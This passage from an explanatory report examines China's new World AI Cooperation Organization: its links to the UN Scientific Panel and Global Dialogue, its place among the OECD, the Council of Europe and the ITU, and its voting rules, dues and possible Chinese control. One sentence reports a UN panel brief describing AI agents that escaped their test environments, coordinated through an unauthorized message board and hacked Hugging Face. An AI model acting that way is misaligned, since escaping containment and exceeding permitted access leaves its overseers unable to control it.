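The network's purpose has also shifted. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Yao sees this as a move away from setting guardrails and towards technical standards and international competition. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members still test for dangerous abilities, so the change is smaller than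 the new names imply.

China has a counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which several research institutes and universities launched in February 2025. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which studies the risks of advanced models and could supply WAICO with experts in its host city. Kenya is the only founding member of the network that has also signed the WAICO agreement. It could bring the network's testing methods to WAICO without waiting for the United States and China to agree.

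## How does it fit with the United Nations and other international AI bodies?

WAICO is independent of the United Nations and has no known formal tie to it. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, WAICO's founding agreement refers to the purposes of the UN Charter. These purposes, which include peace, friendly relations between countries and cooperation on economic and social problems, are so broad that almost any organization could endorse them. The commitment does not give the UN control over WAICO's budget, staff or programmes, or entitle WAICO to UN money.

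Other organizations outside the UN's central bodies have closer links to the UN. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a relationship agreement with the UN and reports to the General Assembly every year. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has a looser link as a General Assembly observer, a status it has held since 2018 that lets it attend and speak but not vote. WAICO could seek either arrangement once it legally exists. The General Assembly decides which organizations become observers, and no country has a veto there.

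On 17 July 2026, a journalist from the Shanghai news outlet The Paper asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian how WAICO related to the UN's AI platforms. Lin said China was committed to advancing AI governance "under the UN framework" and listed what it had done there, but he mentioned no agreement, division of labour or channel between WAICO and those platforms (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Guterres the same day that one of WAICO's three purposes was to support the UN's "primary role" in AI, but did not explain how.

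### What Guterres said and did in Shanghai

Pictures carried by the Bulgarian news agency BTA (2026) show Guterres posing with Wang and the other signatories after the signing on 16 July. In his speech the next morning, he called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and described China's open-source strategy as "an enormous global success".

Guterres asked governments to support two UN projects, a network for AI capacity-building and a planned Global Fund for AI, but he did not invite anyone to join WAICO. Xinhua quoted his remark that every nation needs a seat at the table. In the official text, the United Nations' *Secretary-General* (2026), he went on to say that the table "has now been built" through the UN's own Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua left that sentence out, so its readers could easily have thought he meant WAICO.

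The strongest evidence of UN support comes from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Its *Wang Yi Meets with U.N. Secretary-General António Guterres* (2026) reports that Guterres spoke highly of the proposal and said the UN is ready to "support the WAICO in playing an important role". The UN's own account of his day, *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesperson for the Secretary-General*, covers his speech and his visit to an exhibition on China's weather-warning system, but it gives the meeting with Wang one sentence and does not mention WAICO.

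Guterres also met Xi that afternoon. The United Nations' *CHINA / GUTERRES XI JINPING* (2026) lists AI among the subjects they discussed, but neither it nor the Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with United Nations Secretary General António Guterres* (2026), names WAICO. Guterres probably said something supportive to Wang, but perhaps in weaker terms than reported, since governments tend to report a guest's compliments generously.

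None of this is a UN endorsement. A secretary-general can welcome a project but cannot commit the UN's 193 member states to it, and the General Assembly has adopted no known resolution on WAICO. Guterres's term also ends on 31 December 2026, so any practical support will depend on his successor. His attendance still helped China by giving the ceremony some international standing when the large Western governments had stayed away.

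### The UN's Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI.

Under resolution 79/325, the Panel has 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The secretary-general proposes them after an open call, and the General Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research and publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but does not tell governments what to do.

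The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to Business Standard's *Unchecked AI may pose catastrophic risks, warns UN panel preliminary report* (2026), the experts warned that AI was developing faster than scientific understanding and government policy, so nobody could guarantee that it would not cause catastrophic harm. They also reported that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 percent, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the Brookings Institution in Washington. All other countries, including the rest of WAICO's members, share the remaining tenth.

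The Panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicize the evidence. In September the Panel followed the report with a brief on AI agents. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief described how agents built by OpenAI had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face.

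The Global Dialogue is a yearly meeting of one or two days, open to every UN member state and to companies, researchers and civil society. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, ten days before the WAICO signing. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

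Before the meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This is good evidence that many governments, not just China's, share WAICO's emphasis on development.

The meeting produced an 18-page summary by its two co-chairs but no agreement between governments. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw views converging in four areas: AI's promise for development, the divides that keep countries from benefiting, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for international cooperation. Few governments would object to any of these. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that universal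 membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but makes it hard for governments to agree on anything substantial.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs must consult governments and work out common understandings on priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital technology.

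The Dialogue's future after 2027 is less clear. The General Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet every year, but it scheduled only the 2026 and 2027 meetings and left any wider mandate to the review. It also provided no new money, so the secretariat has to work with the UN's existing resources, and delegates from poor countries depend on voluntary contributions for travel.

The United States takes part in the Dialogue but does not want it to produce rules. The White House adviser it sent to Geneva spoke about adoption and economic growth. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

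### The other international bodies

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, published principles for trustworthy AI in 2019. Since 2024 it has also run the Global Partnership on AI, in which 44 countries take part. The OECD collects data on AI incidents and, for the G7 group of advanced economies, manages a system through which AI companies report how they handle the risks of their models. China does not belong to the OECD or the partnership, but in 2019 it accepted the G20's AI principles, which drew on the OECD's. Brazil, Senegal and Serbia have joined both the partnership and WAICO, so governments evidently do not have to choose between them.

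The Council of Europe, a human-rights organization with 46 member states, has gone furthest in imposing duties. Its AI convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires each party to make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, give people a way to complain, and consider banning uses incompatible with human rights.

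But the convention has large gaps. It leaves out national defence and most research on systems that are not yet in use, and it does not require governments to apply it to activities that protect national security. Governments can choose how to deal with private companies. Each party must report on its measures within two years. The parties meet to discuss these measures and make recommendations, but they cannot fine anyone. The United States signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it, and China has not signed.

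The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. They have no treaty or permanent secretariat, and each host decides whom to invite. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley declaration. At the Paris summit in 2025, China signed the summit's statement but the United States refused.

The most lasting product of the summits is the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. More than 100 experts, nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations, guided the second edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* (2026). The safety report covers many of the same topics as the UN Panel's report, so some duplication already existed before WAICO.

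The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is the UN agency that sets technical standards for communications. Nearly every country is a member, including China and the United States. Its AI standards are voluntary unless a government writes them into law. A workshop at its AI for Good summit in July 2026 covered benchmarking, or comparing models on common tests.

In the same week, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under China's industry ministry, launched an initiative in Geneva to pool tests and testing resources from around the world. The launch came days before the signing in Shanghai. The initiative could have fit naturally within WAICO, so China evidently does not plan to move all its technical cooperation into the new organization.

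| Body | Legal form | Members | Binding duties on AI | Main task | China and the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Treaty organization, probably not yet in force | 38 signatories | None known | Capacity-building and cooperation | China only |
| UN Scientific Panel | Expert body created by the General Assembly | 40 experts | None | Yearly scientific report | Experts do not represent governments |
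| UN Global Dialogue | Yearly meeting created by the General Assembly | Open to all 193 UN members | None | Discussion among governments and others | Open to both |
| OECD and Global Partnership on AI | Treaty organization that runs a partnership | 44 countries | None; the principles are voluntary | Principles, data and company reporting | United States only |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | States that ratify, including non-European ones | Yes, for parties once it is in force | Protecting human rights, democracy and the rule of law | United States has signed but not ratified; China has not signed |
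| AI summits | Series of conferences | Whoever the host invites | None | Declarations and voluntary pledges | Both, though they do not always sign |
| ITU | UN agency with its own treaty | 194 countries | None; AI standards are voluntary | Technical standards | Both |

### Is WAICO the first intergovernmental AI organization?

Xinhua's claim that WAICO is the world's first intergovernmental AI organization is true only if the term is limited to bodies that have their own founding treaty and work only on AI. The OECD and the ITU have treaties, but AI is a small part of their work. The Global Partnership on AI works only on AI, but it has no treaty and relies on the OECD's staff.

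The Council of Europe's AI convention is the closest parallel to the WAICO agreement. It opened for signature almost two years earlier, so the WAICO agreement is not the first AI treaty. The convention does not create a new organization, and its parties meet with support from the Council of Europe's existing secretariat.

Saudi Arabia and four other countries founded the Digital Cooperation Organization in 2020, with a treaty and a secretariat in Riyadh. Oman and Pakistan belong to both that organization and WAICO. The Digital Cooperation Organization covers the whole digital economy, so it doesn't contradict WAICO's claim, but it makes the idea behind WAICO less novel.

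Xinhua's claim was also premature, since the treaty was not in force in July 2026. The word "global" in Xinhua's headline describes an ambition, because about four fifths of UN members have not joined.

### Would another body divide AI governance further?

The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, admitted in February 2026 that so many simultaneous discussions of AI meant fragmentation, as Cheney (2026) reported in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*. The burden falls mainly on small governments. In July 2026, a digital ministry that wanted to follow everything would have needed people at the Global Dialogue, the ITU's summit and a UN forum on the information society in Geneva, all in the same week. The signing and the conference in Shanghai came the week after. A rich country can send separate teams, but a ministry with three AI specialists has to choose which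 meetings to attend.

Conflicting standards would do more damage. If WAICO's members adopted one way of testing AI agents and the United States and its partners adopted another, governments would find it harder to compare results. In July, unnamed experts at a discussion held by Brookings and its partners warned that the United States and China might split over standards for agents, according to Tanner and colleagues. Several also feared that WAICO and the American-led Pax Silica would together make AI governance look like a contest between two blocs.

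Some of the same participants dismissed WAICO as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. They were right about the lack of clear commitments, but they also said few African countries had signed, when ten of the first 29 signatories were African.

Supporters of a new body can reply that the existing ones left out most of the world. A 2024 UN report looked at seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including those of the OECD, the G7 and the Council of Europe. It found that 118 countries took part in none of them, while only seven countries, all developed, took part in all seven, according to UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*. Judging by who took part, about 28 of WAICO's 37 publicly named members were among the 118, so for them WAICO does not replace membership in an earlier AI initiative.

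The figure is a stronger criticism of the Western-led groups than of the UN, because it left out UN agreements such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and predates the Global Dialogue. However, the Dialogue cannot work on a country's problems between its meetings. The best argument for WAICO as an addition to the UN is that a standing organization could do this work, if WAICO gets the staff and budget it needs.

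Two of the seven topics the General Assembly gave the Dialogue, capacity-building and open-source AI, are also among WAICO's known functions. A third, making countries' approaches to governance compatible, is close to WAICO's work on standards. Human rights are a separate topic for the Dialogue but do not appear in the public summaries of WAICO's agreement. A government that dislikes discussing human rights might therefore prefer to work through WAICO, which would weaken the Dialogue even without open disagreement between the two.

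There is little evidence of coordination so far. China is one of more than 20 countries that have nominated centres for the UN's capacity-building network, but it did so as a UN member, not through WAICO. No public document divides the work between WAICO's training and the UN's, or between WAICO's possible projects and the planned Global Fund for AI.

The UN has left room for an arrangement with WAICO. The Dialogue's co-chairs called for more "coherence and complementarity among existing initiatives" and offered the UN as the place to work on it. One participant in the Brookings discussion compared this role to conducting an orchestra, with the UN coordinating existing institutions rather than trying to create new frameworks. WAICO could take part by sharing its work plan with the Dialogue, adopting ITU standards where they exist and opening its courses to countries that have not joined.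 The New York meeting in May 2027 will be an early chance, if WAICO has a secretariat by then.

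## How far will China control it?

China would have limited formal power over WAICO once most founding members had ratified the agreement, because it would hold one vote and no veto. It would have much more influence over matters that rarely come to a vote, such as who works in the Shanghai office, who pays for projects and whose technology the members use.

### Votes

Governments' summaries of the agreement leave out voting and money. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean in Greece, covers much of what is missing in an article-by-article account that quotes from the agreement (Magliveras, 2026). By this account, the Council takes decisions at plenary sessions, where at least two-thirds of the members must be present. It tries to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting.

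Magliveras assumes one vote per member. With 38 members, 26 would make a quorum, and 18 votes would carry a decision at a session of that size. If all 38 voted, blocking a decision would take 13 votes, so China would need twelve allies. It could probably find them, but without them, 26 other members could outvote it.

China's position would be much stronger at the start. According to Magliveras, the agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so after China's and Russia's approvals it would need only one more. Two of the three members would then make a quorum, and two votes would carry a decision, so China and Russia could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations over the third member's objection. Magliveras says one vote would be enough, but two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two unless one of the members abstains. Countries that ratified later could change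 the rules, but they would need a majority.

Deciding by consensus may help China more than the voting rule does. A government that borrows from China, or hopes to get a computing centre from it, has little reason to object publicly to a Chinese proposal it merely dislikes. China could then get its way on most subjects without a vote, and the Council's records would show no disagreement.

### Money

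Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on their classes in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail. The Council may also consider each member's level of development and capacity to pay. In the postal union, the top class pays 50 units and the least developed countries pay half a unit, a ratio of 100 to 1. China's economy is well over a thousand times the size of Togo's, so China would pay a smaller share of the dues on this scale than on one based on national income.

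Magliveras gives no amounts, and the Council has not yet set the scale. If, for example, China paid 50 units and the other 37 members paid an average of five, China would supply about 21 percent of the dues, close to its 20 percent share of the UN's regular budget.

China could gain more influence through voluntary contributions. The agreement lets WAICO accept contributions from governments, international organizations, companies and individuals, and earn revenue from joint projects. The Council must approve outside contributions, and they must not distort WAICO's purposes. But a Chinese ministry or a company such as Alibaba could offer to pay for a project that fits those purposes and also serves China's interests. The World Health Organization gets most of its money from voluntary contributions, and its members have complained for years that donors set its priorities. It isn't known how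 much China will give WAICO, or whether it will pay for the building.

### The head, the staff and the location

The Council will elect its own chairperson with "due regard to equitable geographical distribution", so the post should not always go to the same region. Magliveras notes that the agreement doesn't set out the chairperson's powers. He does not say how WAICO will choose the head of the Secretariat. The head will probably matter more than the chairperson, because the Secretariat works all year and prepares the papers the Council discusses. No government has publicly named a candidate.

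It is unclear whether WAICO will reserve posts below the head for different nationalities or let governments lend it staff. China could easily lend researchers and officials who already live in Shanghai, while Lesotho would struggle to spare one AI specialist. UN staff are barred from taking instructions from any government, including their own, but Magliveras mentions no such rule for WAICO.

As host, China also issues the visas, supplies most of the local employees and has its ministries nearby. President Tokayev of Kazakhstan has proposed holding WAICO's first session in Astana, according to *Токаев предложил провести в Астане первое заседание Всемирной организации по ИИ* (2026) in the Kazakh newspaper Ak Zhaiyk. A session there would be a small concession, since the permanent staff would still work in Shanghai, but it would show that another member can influence where WAICO meets.

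### The agenda and members' dependence

China has already shaped the agenda. Four days after the signing, 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster's news app, listed WAICO's three priorities as capacity-building, practical cooperation between members and support for the UN. The practical cooperation includes promoting "AI Plus", the name of China's own programme for spreading AI through its economy. The report cites unnamed "relevant parties". The Council had not met, so it could not have chosen these priorities, although many members may well agree with them.

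The Council can still change WAICO's direction because the organization's functions are broad, but it is not publicly known who may add or remove items on the Council's agenda.

In the same report, the unnamed officials say that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with others or place unnecessary limits on its AI development. Kazakhstan's behaviour supports the first claim. Three weeks before the WAICO ceremony, its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiev, was in Washington to sign another agreement, the AI Opportunity Partnership, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *Казахстан присоединился к AI Opportunity Partnership* (2026). A country with several suppliers can disagree with China in the Council more easily than one that relies on Chinese cloud services, loans or power grids, whatever the treaty allows.

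### What analysts think China wants

According to Xinhua, Xi's stated motive is to answer the call of the Global South. Most outside analysts look for a further motive, and they disagree about how much WAICO could achieve for China.

Michael Caster, who heads the China programme at the free-expression organization ARTICLE 19, thinks China wants to make its approach to AI seem normal. His comments appear in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS) in Bratislava. He argues that an organization gains influence by bringing governments together, training officials and coordinating research, because these activities gradually change what people accept as good practice. He thinks China would use them to promote state control of information over human rights. Members could then support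 the Chinese approach in older, more important organizations, so WAICO would not have to replace any of them.

Caster's first premise is plausible, since officials often copy rules they have studied. The second has some support. Caster notes that in the week of the signing, China gave a UN cybersecurity body a paper defending each state's sovereignty over its own networks. There is no evidence yet for the last step, because WAICO has not trained anyone. It will also be hard to test. Belarus, Cuba and Iran favoured state control of information long before they signed, so their agreement with China would prove little. A change of position by Brazil, Kenya or Senegal would be stronger evidence.

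According to Magliveras, A. Basu of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, also expects China to use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. This would not require much control, since China would only need members to prepare a common position in Shanghai before they met in New York.

Chatham House sees WAICO as a bid to set rules, helped by the popularity of China's cheap open-weight models. It cites a South China Morning Post figure of nearly one billion downloads for Alibaba's Qwen models. This argument rests on the weak premise that people who use a country's models will also accept its rules. A ministry can run Qwen and still copy the European Union's AI Act. A Chinese official told Chatham House privately that Beijing plans to expand the membership greatly, mostly in the Global South. More members would make WAICO look more representative, but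 China's single vote would become a smaller share of the total.

Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the French bank Natixis and the Brussels think tank Bruegel, told CEIAS that China wants to reduce American companies' market share and prices by making open-weight models the world's default. But Chinese companies can't charge much for models that anyone can download, and competition among them keeps profits low. If she is right, free models are a poor means of controlling WAICO's members. China can't take back a downloaded model, and companies that earn little may not be able to pay for training and computing centres for long.

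The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Beijing offers countries of the Global South an alternative* (2026) describes the aim of the July conference as uniting the Global South around China's vision of AI governance. Ukraine is at war with Russia, a founding member, which gives the agency a reason to view the organization negatively. Even if China has this aim, it may not achieve it.

Supporters present WAICO as a real forum for developing countries. Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, called it "a major step forward" that would raise countries' overall capacity to govern AI. Joseph Muliaro Wafula, who directs an AI centre in Kenya, said WAICO could move faster because Kenyan and Chinese universities already work together in a UN-supported network. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, which Chen runs, compiled both remarks in *Does AI Governance Need a "Circle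 of Friends"?* (2026), so the selection is friendly to WAICO. Wafula is right that the universities already work together, but this slightly weakens the case for WAICO because they did so without it.

After the 2025 proposal, the Beijing-based commentator Xu Ying described a more ambitious organization in *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, written for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN. A fund would collect a modest royalty on companies' AI revenues and use it to reduce inequality between countries, so the amount would not depend on China's generosity. Companies would have voting rights, and a rapid response unit would deal with emergencies. None of these features appears in Magliveras's account of the treaty. Either the negotiators dropped them or they were never part of China's plan.

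Another argument for the forum is that WAICO belongs to a wider group of countries. Magliveras cites A. Sytnik of Russia's BRICS Expert Council, who suggests that it grew out of BRICS and the group's 2025 statement on AI, with China taking the lead. The overlap in membership supports this, but India's absence counts against it.

Veronika Blablová, a research fellow at CEIAS, doubts that rule-making is the right place to start. She writes that, on present evidence, WAICO is mostly a "container" for things China already does with individual countries. She expects it to bring China more partners, steady support at the UN and channels for Chinese technology. Standards would then spread more through the equipment and models that countries install than through documents. She adds that frequent changes in American policy, such as short-lived export licences for foreign access to Anthropic's models,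 may make China look like the steadier partner.

Blablová's view fits the record so far better than the others, because China's training courses, its weather system and the Lao language model all began before WAICO. The experts in the Brookings discussion who called WAICO an optics exercise held a similar view. But Blablová was writing 20 days before Magliveras published his account, and said little was known about how WAICO would work or be funded. An organization with compulsory dues and majority voting could become more than a container if its members used it.

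### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) offers nearly eleven years of evidence about how China behaves in an organization it started. Xi proposed the bank in 2013, and it opened in Beijing in January 2016 to lend money for projects such as railways and power lines.

China supplied about 30 percent of the bank's capital and has roughly 26 percent of the votes. Ordinary decisions need a simple majority of the votes cast, so China can't block them alone. The most important decisions need three-quarters of all votes and the support of two-thirds of the members. These include electing or removing the president, raising the capital and amending the bank's founding articles. China is the only member that can block them by itself. The United States has a similar veto over amendments to the World Bank's articles.

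The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has more than 100 members, including Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and South Korea. The United States and Japan have not joined. The bank has had two presidents, Jin Liqun and, since January 2026, Zou Jiayi. Both are Chinese and former vice-ministers of finance. This is not unusual for a bank with one dominant founder, since every permanent president of the World Bank has been American.

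China's political rivals have been able to borrow from the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. India is the largest borrower, and in June 2020 the bank approved a $750 million loan for its response to Covid-19 in the same week that Chinese and Indian soldiers fought a deadly battle on their border. The Philippines has borrowed too, despite its dispute with China over the South China Sea. In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, the bank suspended its activities in Russia and Belarus, although China opposed sanctions on Russia. The suspension also protected the bank's standing with Western investors, who buy its bonds, so it doesn't prove that the other members overruled China.

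The most serious accusation against the bank came from Bob Pickard, the Canadian who ran its global communications. He resigned in June 2023, left China, and said that Communist Party members dominated the bank, comparing them to a secret police. The bank called the accusations baseless. Canada froze its dealings with the bank and began a review. In July, the bank published an internal review that found no evidence of improper influence on its decisions. Canada extended the freeze indefinitely in December 2023.

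Pickard's account is one insider's testimony, and no one has publicly identified a loan that party members changed. But the bank investigated itself, and party members could influence appointments, promotions and which proposals reach the board without any sign of it in the lending record. WAICO's Secretariat would be open to the same kind of influence.

The comparison with WAICO fails in two ways. The AIIB has capital and raises more money by selling bonds, so it must persuade investors and credit-rating agencies that politics does not decide its loans. WAICO will not depend on the bond market. The bank also has Western members with money at stake and officials who read its accounts closely. No large Western democracy belongs to WAICO, and its poorer members have fewer people to check what the Secretariat does. China has a weaker legal position in WAICO than in the bank, but it will face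 less scrutiny.

Hárs, in Ludovika, also mentions the New Development Bank, which the five original BRICS countries founded. It is more like WAICO in that it has its headquarters in Shanghai and no large Western member. The five founders have equal votes, and the bank's presidents have come from India and Brazil, so China can host an organization without choosing one of its own citizens to lead it. But India, Brazil and Russia had enough influence to insist on equality when they negotiated that bank, and India is not in WAICO.

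### Signs to watch

| Sign | Would suggest control | Would suggest partnership |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | China and its companies pay for most programmes | Dues cover the core work, and several members fund projects |
| Senior staff | Mostly Chinese, with many on loan from ministries | Open recruitment and department heads from several regions |
| First rules | Three or four members adopt permanent rules | The rules are temporary until more members ratify |
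| Decisions | Chinese proposals always pass unchanged | The Council rejects or substantially changes some of them |
| Technology | Projects use only Chinese models and cloud services | Members choose their suppliers |
| Publications | No criticism of Chinese products | Test results appear even when a Chinese model does badly |

If WAICO publishes its accounts, its budget will be the easiest sign of Chinese control to judge. A Chinese share of about a fifth would be similar to what China pays at the UN. If China paid well over half, the other members could not keep WAICO running without it, which could make them reluctant to oppose it. A Chinese head would reveal less, since the World Bank has traditionally been led by Americans, but a Chinese head with mostly Chinese deputies would more strongly suggest Chinese control.

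Decisions against China's wishes would be the most convincing sign of partnership, but they may be hard to see, because governments usually withdraw a proposal before it fails. Smaller refusals would be easier to find, such as the Council turning down money from a Chinese company or sending back a Chinese draft standard for changes that Brazil or Indonesia had requested.
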